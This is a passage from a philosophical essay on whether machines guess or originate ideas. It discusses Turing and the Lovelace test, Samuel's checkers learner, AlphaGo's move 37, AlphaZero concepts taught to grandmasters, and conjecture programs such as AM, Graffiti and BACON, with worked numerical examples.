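Turing also described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he illustrated searching with a puzzle: find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can try 51, then 52, and so on, or it can try numbers at random. The only solution is 81, so counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st attempt, while random picks with repeats allowed would take 149 attempts on average. Turing preferred random search for learning because he expected many kinds of behaviour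 to satisfy the teacher. With either method, the machine picks each number before checking whether it is right. This is more like guessing than what the Bernoulli program does, although one could object that the machine is only testing these numbers and does not offer any of them as its answer.

In *Can Machines Think?*, an early reply to Turing, Mays doubts that this kind of learning amounts to much. He says that a programmed machine is not a blank slate, because a programmer has put a selection of ideas there. He also wonders whether rewarding and punishing a machine is any more than switching its power on and off. The first objection is fair, but it does not distinguish machines from children, who are not blank slates either, as Mays himself suggests. The second is about feeling. Turing had said that his definitions of reward and punishment do not assume that the machine feels anything,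 and a machine could acquire new rules without feeling anything.

### Who gets the credit

In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he was inclined to say that the machine "had originated something". He preferred this to claiming that the behaviour was implicit in the program and that the originality therefore lay entirely with the programmers. He said we can give a machine orders without knowing what their consequences will be, just as a seed comes up whether or not the person who planted it understands germination.

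This proposal makes originality depend on what the programmers foresaw. Suppose two programmers run the same program on identical machines and get the same interesting result. One had predicted it after a week of calculation, and the other had not. On Turing's proposal, only the second programmer's machine originated anything, even though both machines did the same thing. Delacroix gives a human example of the same problem. An attentive mother may be unable to predict what her toddler will do, but that alone doesn't make the toddler original.

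Turing had also written a program that shows that even a small program can be unpredictable. It used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer and, given any sixteen-digit number, produced another number in response. He defied anyone to study the answers and then predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Few people would say that the program originated its answers. Turing could reply that they weren't interesting, but then his proposal depends mostly on whether a result is interesting, and he does not say what makes it so.

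The seed comparison suggests that it is better to give credit to the source of a result. A gardener can't take credit for the shape of a flower, however well they understand germination, because the shape came largely from the seed's genes. If we give credit this way, the credit for the Bernoulli program belongs to Lovelace and the mathematicians she drew on, however much its output surprises people. With a machine that has learned, some of the credit may have to go elsewhere.

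*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) applies Turing's reply to language models that look for themes in research material. It proposes asking whether a system produces novel, informative and useful insights. This is a better test than surprise, because a result can be new and useful whether or not anybody foresaw it. Surprise also doesn't show that a result is new. In the paper's own example, researchers are often surprised when a model finds themes that human researchers have also found.

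Mays would object that what matters is how a machine gets its result, and that a logic machine only sorts and classifies. He compares it to a man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin into the back page of a racing paper. The man was right, but this does not mean that he exercised conscious judgment. The example is convincing about judgment, but it also suggests that guessing doesn't require judgment, because picking a horse with a pin is clearly guessing. Mays could still insist that only the man guessed, not the pin, since the man had a question about the race and took the horse under the pin as his answer.

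### The Lovelace test

The computer scientists and philosophers who proposed the Lovelace test wanted a stricter standard than surprise. They call Turing's reply to Lovelace "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Computers do things we didn't intend because we are careless or not clever enough, or because the hardware fails, and the test's proposers think none of these cases counts as originating something. They also distrust the Turing test because they think it rewards builders for tricking the judges.

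Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, therefore ask whether the designer can account for what the machine did. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

1. It produces some output.
2. The output is not a fluke hardware error, and comes from processes that the machine can repeat.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced the output by appeal to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

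This test is stricter than asking whether anybody was surprised. The ninth Bernoulli number might surprise Lovelace, but she could explain it by going through her table, so the Engine would fail. Turing's number program would fail too, since he could explain answers that other people couldn't predict.

But the third condition still measures what somebody doesn't know. The encyclopedia objects that it does not specify how detailed the explanation must be. If the designer has to account for every detail, such as why a long program printed 3.16 and not 3.17, then nearly any complicated program will pass. A large network trained to label photographs would pass, although nobody thinks labelling a photograph of a cat is especially creative. If a rough explanation is enough, such as that the machine processed an input to produce an output, then no machine will pass, and neither will any person,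 because the same can be said of people.

Originality also can't depend on whether someone can explain how a thing was produced. Suppose that a program passes on Monday, and on Tuesday its designer works out how it produced its output. The program would no longer pass, even though it did the same thing on both days. Likewise, if a neuroscientist could one day explain every step by which Lovelace came to write Note G, she would still have written it.

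Delacroix avoids this problem by asking what the originator is trying to do. In her view, originating something means trying to challenge other people's expectations while remaining intelligible to them, and today's machines cannot interpret those expectations. This may be a good account of what artists do, but guessing requires much less, since D.B. was not trying to change anyone's expectations when he said "X".

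Later versions of the Lovelace test drop the condition about the designer, so the result no longer depends on how well the designer understands the machine. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, offers a test based on the creation of artistic works. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) explains that a human judge sets constraints, which the machine has to meet at least as well as an average person would. But the test doesn't measure how the machine produced its output, which Mays would say is the only thing that matters.

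## Samuel's checkers program and AlphaGo: machines that learned to play

Turing had little success with the machine he tried to teach. A few years later Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers, and in February 1956 it appeared on television. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that such a program could learn to play better than its author after 8 or 10 hours of play. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features of a position that might matter. He didn't tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether it helped or hurt, because he didn't know.

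### Looking ahead and keeping score

Samuel estimated that following every possible game of checkers to its end would require examining about 10^40 moves. At three billion moves a second, that would take 10^21 centuries. The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, counting both players' moves. It normally stopped after three, continued further if captures were pending, and never went beyond 20.

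It then scored each position it had reached, multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. The features included how freely each side could move and control of the centre. A high score meant the position looked good for the program.

The program assumed that its opponent would choose the reply that was worst for the program, so it couldn't simply head for the highest score. Suppose one move leads to a position scoring 7 or −3, depending on the reply, and another leads to 2 or 1. The first move is then worth −3 and the second is worth 1, so the program would play the second. It applied the same reasoning backwards through every move it had looked at, usually within about 30 seconds.

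### Learning from a deeper search

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In the first, the program stored positions it had met and their scores. When it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position, that position's score already reflected three more moves, so the program was in effect looking six ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played very good openings, but Samuel rated it overall as only a rather better-than-average novice.

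The second kind is more relevant to guessing, because it gave the program a way to judge positions it had never seen. The program scored a position directly and compared the result with the score it got by searching ahead. If the two disagreed, it treated the direct score as wrong. Both scores used the same features and weights, but the search score was usually based on more information, because searching ahead can reveal a capture three moves away that the direct score misses.

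The following example is a simplified version of the update. Suppose that there are two features, with weights of 4 and 1, and that in the current position their values are 1 and −2. The direct score is

4 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 2

If the search gives 5, the direct score was 3 too low. The program changes each weight by a small step, say 0.1, times the error, times the value of the feature. The first weight rises by 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3 and the second changes by 0.1 × 3 × (−2) = −0.6. The weights are now 4.3 and 0.4, and the new score is

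4.3 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = 3.5

This is halfway from 2 to 5. If the search kept giving 5, each further update would halve the remaining error, and after the third the second weight would be −0.05. The program would now count against itself a feature it used to count in its favour.

Samuel's program set its weights indirectly. It recorded how well the sign of each feature's contribution matched the sign of the error, and it set the weights from these correlations. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38. When one of the 16 had repeatedly shown the weakest correlation, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top.

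The program did much of its practice by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights during a game while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a poor set of weights.

Alpha started the first test, of 28 games, with equal weights. It played extremely poorly for the first seven games, but by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player. The computer was no faster in the last game than in the first, so the improvement must have come from the weights. The improvement was unsteady, though. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and after 28 games the program still couldn't win with two kings against one in a double corner.

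Later accounts often exaggerated how good the program became. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an assessment by Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote a much stronger checkers program. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the nation's foremost players, but Nealey had never won a major event and lost the game through an elementary blunder. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players in the world championship match. It could beat Samuel and some good amateurs, but not the best players. Beating Samuel is enough to show that the program was not simply returning moves he had given it, because it played better than he did.

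### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal Science in May 1960, Norbert Wiener (1960) rejected the popular view that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His main example was checkers programs that learn. He admitted that they had only a fixed list of factors to consider, but people who had played them said that they showed originality, both in their unforeseen tactics and in how they weighted their strategy.

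Samuel replied in the same journal that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the main part of his answer. A machine is not a genie and has no will, he wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. In his view, to believe otherwise is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Oddly, Samuel was arguing that his own program had contributed nothing, against a mathematician who argued that it was original.

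"Put in" has the same ambiguity as "told". Samuel put in the rules of checkers, the list of features and the method for changing the weights. He did not put in the weights, because their correct sizes and signs were unknown, according to his paper. He did not put in the moves either, since the program came to play better than he did.

Samuel could answer that what he had written implied the weights. The program received nothing from outside during self-play, so everything it ended up with followed from his work, just as the Bernoulli numbers followed from Lovelace's table. This is true, but it makes "put in" mean no more than "follows from". By that standard, anyone who explains the rules of checkers to a child has put in every good strategy the child will ever find, because the rules determine which strategies are good. Although the weights followed from what Samuel wrote, the program could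 still have been guessing, since people can be unsure what follows from things they already know.

Samuel's two alternatives, magic and the illusion of will, leave out the most plausible explanation. The weights came from an ordinary mechanical process that compared scores over many games, which is neither magic nor a threat to anyone's will. His point about people also faces the parity argument. Many philosophers think that people could have wills even if their brains turned out to be mechanical, because having a will means acting for reasons, not escaping the laws of nature. If they are right, being mechanical wouldn't by itself stop a machine from having a will. But Samuel can deny that his own program had a will without winning that argument, and there is no reason to think it had one.

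Wiener's side of the case also has weaknesses. Unforeseen tactics can surprise people without being original, and the testimony of defeated opponents is weak evidence. The point about weighting is better, because the weights came from play and not from the programmer. But the program could only weigh features that Samuel had thought of or stumbled on. He wanted it to produce its own features, but wrote that nobody had yet devised a satisfactory way to do this. If originality means finding a new way to see the game, the program had very little of it.

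Nealey, who had played Samuel's program more than most people, thought it might find an extraordinary move that a gifted human would miss, and would do so by sticking to its instructions. He called its "complete lack of imagination" its most formidable strength. A program can lack imagination and still find such a move, which suggests that Wiener and Samuel were partly describing the same thing in different words.

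### Borrowed aims

Samuel's remark about intentions is harder to answer than his remark about the program's output. He fixed the feature that compared the number of pieces on each side so that having more pieces was good, and the program could adjust only the weights of its other features. He pointed out that reversing the fixed feature's sign would make the program play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose pieces, and that practice would only make it better at that game. He described the sign as one of the instructions defining the machine's task.

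The fixed feature also kept the learning connected to the game. The program learned by making its direct scores agree with its searches. As Samuel noted, it could otherwise have achieved perfect agreement by scoring positions on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, and it would have learned nothing about checkers.

So Samuel supplied the aim, and without it the program's scores would not have been estimates of anything. Wiener didn't dispute this, but he worried that "the purpose put into the machine" might differ from the purpose that people really had. His example is a bottle factory programmed to meet its owner's aim of maximum productivity. It fills warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt.

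This is a problem for Samuel's claim that a machine's apparent intentions are always the programmer's. His own tests provide a small example. During the second series of games, a programming error disabled the procedure by which Beta adopted Alpha's weights. The computer did exactly what Samuel's program specified, which was not what he intended. Samuel (1981), in comments on an older paper of Wiener's, still accused those who shared Wiener's fears of "flaying the computer for man's failings". That may be a fair account of who is to blame when a program goes wrong, but accepting it means accepting that what people put into a program can differ from what they mean.

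D.B. guessed even though his aim came from the experimenters, so a borrowed aim does not prevent guessing. The best objection is that D.B. made the aim his own by agreeing to help, whereas Samuel's program had no say. This difference is real, but it is less clear that it matters to guessing, since a pupil who is forced to answer and doesn't care about the question still guesses.

A program whose goal came from someone else is also different from a device with no goal. An automatic process had optimised the weights of Samuel's program toward a goal, and while running, the program compared possible moves by how well they served that goal. In this limited sense, it pursued the goal. A sensor wired to print "X" or "O" has not been optimised toward a goal and does not compare options by how well they serve one.

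### Move 37

Go is a much larger game than checkers. The players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and no computer can search far enough to settle a typical position. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game became the most famous of the match. According to Google Arts & Culture, the professional player Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, said the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would have played it.

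AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search, as Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo* explains. One network, trained on a large collection of human games, predicted the next move by giving each legal move a probability that a human player would choose it. The other, trained on games that AlphaGo played against itself, estimated who would win from a given position. The search tried out sequences of moves, using the first network to choose which moves to try and the second to help judge the resulting positions.

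A simplified version of the rule for choosing which move to try next is

priority = average result so far + p × √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the probability that a human would play the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. Suppose N is 10,000. The search has tried a familiar move, with p at 0.4, 9,900 times, with an average result of 0.50. It has tried a strange move, with p at 0.0001, 100 times, with an average of 0.56. The familiar move's priority is about 0.504 and the strange one's is about 0.560, so the search tries the strange one next. A low probability makes the search slow to consider a move, but once the search has some results for the move, they affect its priority far more than the probability does. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

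According to Google, the probability that a human would play move 37 was about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo chose the move because its separate estimate of its chance of winning compared well with its estimates for the alternatives. The 1 in 10,000 figure therefore doesn't mean that AlphaGo made a wild gamble, as people sometimes assume.

Move 37 was remarkable because it was both rare and strong. So was Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. Google put the odds of a human playing either move at 1 in 10,000. Rarity alone isn't impressive. After 36 moves, about 325 points on the board are still empty. If 300 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen, a human would play one of the 300 about 3% of the time, and most such moves would be mistakes.

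The human games that AlphaGo learned from counted against move 37, because the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from them. This undercuts a reply Samuel might have made, that thousands of human players had put the move into AlphaGo. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that AlphaGo must have learned the value of such a move by playing against itself. Training involved several sources of randomness, so another AlphaGo with the same code and the same human games might never have explored moves of that kind and might not have played move 37. The programmers therefore can't have told AlphaGo to play it, even by implication. Samuel's claim relies on a link between what the programmers wrote and what the program did, and the randomness breaks that link, though it doesn't make the move a guess.

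Google described AlphaGo as "really a human achievement". That is reasonable as a statement about who built it, just as a coach deserves credit for training a player, but it doesn't follow that a human chose its moves.

### Whether a value estimate is a guess

A value estimate is an answer to the question of who will win from a given position. Neither AlphaGo nor anyone else could work out the answer. AlphaGo based its estimate on a great many earlier games, but the estimate could be wrong. Under the working definition of a guess as an answer given without certainty, the estimate is a guess if a number such as 0.56 can count as uncertain.

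Samuel's scores fit the definition less well. A score of 3.5 is not a probability, and nothing in it indicates how reliable it is. It resembles an estimate by eye that a table is about two metres long. People would call that estimate a guess, but the person making it knows that measuring the table might prove it wrong.

Both programs had a partial substitute for this knowledge, because they treated their first estimates as provisional. If a search gave a different answer, Samuel's program changed its score for the position and its weights, and AlphaGo revised its averages as it tried more lines. The pocket calculator that multiplies 0.68 by 2 never revises its answer. The programs also used what they had learned from some positions to judge new ones, and so went beyond their evidence, as guessers do. That separates them from a radio-controlled clock, which nobody thinks guesses the time.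 The clock also corrects itself, but only by copying a better signal.

On Holguín's account, the guess would be AlphaGo's move, not its estimate. AlphaGo had to settle on one move when its estimates left the best move uncertain. If a choice can be as automatic as Holguín allows, this is fairly close to choosing in his sense.

None of this shows that AlphaGo understood that it was playing Go. It used its estimates as a person playing Go uses guesses, and anyone who thinks guessing requires nothing more should accept that it guessed. But move 37 should not persuade someone who thinks a guesser must also understand the question.

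### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing itself, without human games or a list of features. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could detect many human chess concepts in the activity inside its network. The network had learned the kind of features that Samuel had to supply to his program. This is evidence against the suspicion that such programs win by sheer calculation and learn nothing that deserves to be called knowledge.

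Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They started from positions in which an earlier and a later version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as in the rejected ones. In their notation, z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists of activity values for the preferred and rejected lines, and the concept is the list of numbers v that satisfies

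v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, while keeping the total size of the numbers in v as small as possible. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, as in Samuel's scores.

Schut and colleagues kept a pattern only if they could teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions that involved it. This requirement removed 97.6% of the patterns they had found. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because positions from human games could account for them just as well as positions from AlphaZero's games did.

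Finally, they tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations, and last tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues reported the scores without saying which player earned which score.

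| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles shown in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

These percentages correspond to 12 puzzles in each phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. Together they solved 13 of 52 before the lessons and 24 of 52 afterwards. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. No comparison group tried the second set without the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from getting used to the format. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero and not the quality of a player's chess. However, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which counted as a failure.

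The players' comments are in some ways more informative than the scores. In one puzzle, the natural move is to bring a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, where it tempted Black to drive it away with a pawn, and then moved it to the good one. This lost time, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, enough in one line of play to justify giving up White's queen. The grandmaster played the natural move and afterwards called AlphaZero's "clever". The same player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lessons and two of four afterwards. The lessons did not succeed in teaching another concept, which involved valuing space above extra pieces. One player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle for that concept but missed it in a later one.

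Provoking pawn moves with a bishop is an old idea, and Schut and colleagues say that many of the concepts combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, so AlphaZero had not discovered a whole new theory of chess. But speed alone doesn't easily explain the results. The grandmasters could not calculate as fast as AlphaZero, yet they seem to have learned something from its play that they could apply to positions they hadn't seen.

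### The goal was given and the rest is search

An objector can accept all these results and still say that a machine is only doing what it was told when it searches for ways to reach a goal someone else set. People told each of these programs what counts as winning, and everything else was a search for moves that would win.

The part about the goal is correct. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, distinguishes the final goal of a plan, which is always the best possible result, from intermediate goals, such as controlling more of the board. AlphaZero arrived at intermediate goals itself, much as Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" would allow, but never at the final goal. Human players don't invent the aim of checkmate either, though they can decide to play for a draw,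 to confuse a tired opponent or to give up chess.

The rest can be called search and still involve guessing, and if anything the label suggests that it did. Wiener contrasted checkers with tic-tac-toe, where a player can consider every possibility. A program that did this could find the right move without guessing. Samuel's program had to estimate because it stopped searching long before the end of the game. Later in the same game, when only a few moves remained and its search found a forced win, it could calculate the result instead, and it printed an announcement that it would win.

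The objection is stronger against the idea that these programs were original. The rules of a board game determine every legal move, so even move 37 was chosen from a fixed list. AlphaZero's concepts were not on any list, but it never stated them, and people had to extract them from its network. Someone making a mathematical conjecture has to come up with the statement as well as judge whether it is likely to be true.

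## AM and Graffiti: programs written to make conjectures

In his Stanford University doctoral thesis, *AM*, Douglas Lenat (1976) described a program meant to guess and speculate. AM was designed to develop new mathematical concepts and propose plausible claims about them, starting with whatever looked most interesting. It was not given a theorem to prove or a game to win. The thesis opens with a remark by the mathematician George Pólya, who thought that people could build a machine to draw conclusive inferences but never one to draw plausible ones.

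### How AM worked

AM started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets, equality and union. Each had about 25 slots for things like its definition, examples, generalisations and worth, and most of the slots were blank. AM had no information about numbers or proofs. It only filled in blank slots, but this sometimes produced a new concept with blank slots of its own.

About 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, guided AM's work. Some proposed tasks, which AM kept in a list with the reasons for each task and a number for its priority. AM repeatedly carried out the task at the top of the list. Other rules defined new concepts. For example, when a function matched each member of one set to a member of an ordered set, one rule led AM to study the members of the first set whose results fell at either extreme. If the function lists a number's divisors and the lists are ordered by length, the primes are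 at the short end because they have only two divisors.

Under another rule, if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker test may be more interesting. This rule led AM to numbers. Few of the sets AM compared were equal, so it weakened its definition of equality. Roughly, two lists are equal if their first items match and the rest of the lists are equal too. Deleting the part about the first items leaves only a test of whether the lists have the same length. AM then converted every list to a standard form by replacing each item with the symbol T, so any list of three items became T, T, T. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, points out that AM used the rule for this step only once, and that it was Lenat who named the resulting lists "Numbers".

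AM then defined addition, squares and primes, and arrived at multiplication in four ways. It conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The second claim, Goldbach's conjecture, dates from 1742. According to Haase, AM reached it by restricting addition to primes and finding that the results covered the even numbers.

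Some of AM's conjectures were wrong. It defined numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way, such as 8 (3 + 5). It proposed several claims about these numbers by analogy with factorisation, then found that none fitted the examples. Lenat hadn't told AM which claims would fit, and AM couldn't work that out before testing them. Proposing claims in this way is closer to guessing than anything in Lovelace's table for the Bernoulli numbers.

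Lenat, however, supplied AM's standards for what was interesting, much as Samuel gave his program the definition of winning. He notes that AM considers a reason good if and only if "it was told that by a heuristic rule".

### How much Lenat supplied

In *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat judged that about 130 of the 200 new concepts were reasonable to explore and about two dozen were significant. He called the rest "real losers". One was an operation that tests whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, True or False, into an unrelated set.

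Only two of AM's ideas were both good and new to Lenat. One was the set of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat worked out a small theory of these numbers by hand, and later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915. The other applied Goldbach's conjecture to angles. Any angle from 0 to 180 degrees is within one degree of the sum of two angles that each measure 0, 1 or a prime number of degrees.

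Lenat had a good reason for counting only ideas that were new to him. If he already knew an idea, he wrote, his heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path to that knowledge". By this standard, AM's rediscovery of the primes is weak evidence of originality, because Lenat knew about primes when he wrote the rule about extremes. The numbers with many divisors are better evidence, because AM found them by applying the same rule to the opposite extreme, which Lenat had not been thinking about.

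When Lenat removed the concept of equality from AM, it never reached numbers, so its success depended heavily on the concepts it started with. But when he added some concepts from geometry, which took a day, the rules for operations worked just as well there. AM defined parallel lines and similar triangles, among other things. The rules would have been useless in geometry if they had only encoded a path from sets to primes.

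Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's techniques were obscure in spite of its impressive performance. One published rule applies when two expressions are "structurally similar", but includes no definition of similarity. Some rules were also mixed in with the rest of the code. AM's discoveries might therefore have depended mainly on procedures that Lenat never explained. Lenat conceded some sloppiness, since he had often written several rules as one block of code. If each block counts as one rule, there were about 150. But he maintained that the method for choosing tasks was as simple as he had said, and that much of AM's power came from writing and testing tiny Lisp programs.

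Much of AM's success turned out to depend on Lisp. AM had stalled for lack of new heuristics, so Lenat designed his next program, Eurisko, to discover them in the way AM had discovered concepts. At first Eurisko almost always produced useless rules, and Lenat (1983) explained why in *EURISKO*. AM worked by making small changes to pieces of Lisp, and Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to a useful mathematical definition often gives another useful one. For example, AM got from equality to equal length just by deleting part of a short program. Lisp isn't related to heuristics in this way, so small changes to a good heuristic usually ruined it.

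In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conceded that any system that produces enough short Lisp programs will produce some that an observer can interpret as mathematical concepts. This weakens the case for AM considerably, because some of its success came from Lisp and some from the person reading the output. But it does not follow that somebody had put the results in. Notation also makes some ideas easier for mathematicians to find, and we still credit them with those ideas.

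Nobody measured how much each part contributed to AM's results. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich wrote in 1987 that AM was a success because its behaviour was interesting and new, but a methodological failure because no follow-up studies had established why it worked.

### How Graffiti chooses a conjecture

In 1984, the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that makes conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. The program stores a collection of graphs, calculates properties of each one, such as the number of points, and then considers formulas relating these properties. According to *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023), Fajtlowicz used it to conjecture simple inequalities, for example that one property is never greater than another, or than the sum of two others.

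Many such formulas are true but pointless, so Fajtlowicz gave Graffiti a rule called the Dalmatian heuristic. *The Optimist* (2024) describes it as two tests. A formula must hold for every stored graph, and it must give a stronger limit than the earlier conjectures for at least one of those graphs. According to Fajtlowicz, the program checks whether a formula adds anything before it checks whether the formula is correct.

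Suppose the program stores four graphs: a path of 3 points, a triangle, a cycle of 4 points, and a star with one central point linked to 3 others. It searches for an upper limit on the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. It has already kept the formula "the number of points minus one", and the new candidate is "the highest number of links at any point".

| Graph | Largest unlinked set | Highest number of links at a point | Points minus one |
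|---|---|---|---|
| Path of 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cycle of 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Star with 3 outer points | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Path of 5 (not stored) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The candidate holds for all four stored graphs, and on the cycle of 4 points it gives a limit of 2, where the old formula gives 3, so the program keeps it. But the candidate is false. In a path of 5 points, the first, third and fifth have no links between them, which makes an unlinked set of 3, yet no point has more than two links. The error grows with the length of the path. A path of 101 points has an unlinked set of 51, and still no point has more than two links.

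The formula holds for all nine connected graphs with two, three or four points and first fails at five, so storing a few more small graphs would not have prevented the mistake.

If someone now adds the path of 5 to the collection, the program will drop the formula and look for another. One possibility uses the largest number of links that share no points, which is 1 for the path of 3, the triangle and the star, and 2 for the cycle and the path of 5. Under the new formula, the largest unlinked set is no bigger than the number of points minus this number. This gives limits of 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so the formula passes both tests. It is also true of every graph, because an unlinked set has to leave out at least one end of each of those links. The program has no access to this argument, so it has only the same kind of evidence for this formula as it had for the false one.

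The two tests involve a trade-off similar to the one Dorst and Mandelkern found in human guesses. "Points minus one" is a safer but less informative answer than "the highest number of links", and Graffiti is designed to choose the more informative answer until a counterexample turns up.

### What became of the conjectures

Fajtlowicz circulated Graffiti's conjectures among mathematicians, who proved some and refuted others. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of the best known, that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is at most the size of the largest unlinked set. For the path of 5 in the table, the average distance is 2 and the largest unlinked set has 3 points. *The Optimist* cites 26 works on graph theory and eight on mathematical chemistry to which Graffiti's conjectures contributed. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how many of the conjectures were true,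 and a count of published papers would favour the successes, since few people write papers about conjectures that are easily refuted.

*Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proves three conjectures made by Graffiti.pc, Ermelinda DeLaViña's later version of Graffiti. By July 2026 people had also submitted proofs of all three that the proof checker Lean can verify. Another successor, Randy Davila's TxGraffiti, uses optimisation to find formulas that give the exact value for as many stored graphs as possible. *In Reverie Together* (Davila, Brimkov and Pepper, 2025) presents four TxGraffiti conjectures that people had tried and failed to prove or refute.

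The most ambitious successor is *AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026), which also tries to refute its own conjectures. It starts with a few hundred graphs and 59 properties. It discards conjectures that follow from 559 known relations and tests the rest on 348,207 graphs. These include every connected graph with up to nine points, so the false formula in the example would fail immediately. The program then searches for new counterexamples and adds any it finds to its table before the next round of conjectures. After several rounds, 6,522 conjectures survived, and Pastorek proved some of the interesting ones by hand. The program can also translate conjectures into Lean and pass them to language models trained to write proofs, but so far these models have proved only trivial test statements.

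Pastorek acknowledges that programs of this kind produce false conjectures, true ones that are already known, true ones that are trivial, and "monster" conjectures that fit the stored graphs only by combining many terms and odd constants. Trivial conjectures still get through AutoGraphForge's filters. Holding for 348,207 graphs is much better evidence than holding for four, but there are infinitely many graphs, and a conjecture can hold for all the small ones and fail for a large one.

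### Popper, Hempel and Simon on rules for discovery

Many philosophers of science have doubted that rules could produce new hypotheses. Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that there is no logical method of having new ideas. He thought logic can help scientists test a hypothesis, but how someone came up with it is a question for psychology. Carl Hempel, in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), described hypotheses as guesses that scientists invent to account for facts, and denied that any general rules could derive them mechanically from data. For example, the term "atom" does not appear in the measurements that a theory about atoms explains, and no rule for processing those measurements would supply it.

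Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, replied to Popper in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973). He separated finding a pattern in data from claiming that the pattern will continue. Only the claim raises the old problem of how to justify inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones. Some methods of finding patterns are plainly faster than others, so there can be good and bad rules for finding them.

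Simon later worked with Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow on BACON, a program that applied such rules. If two quantities rise together, BACON considers their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it considers their product. If a result is constant, it proposes a law. Here is how the rules apply to a planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the time it takes to go round, P, with the Earth's values set to 1:

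| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

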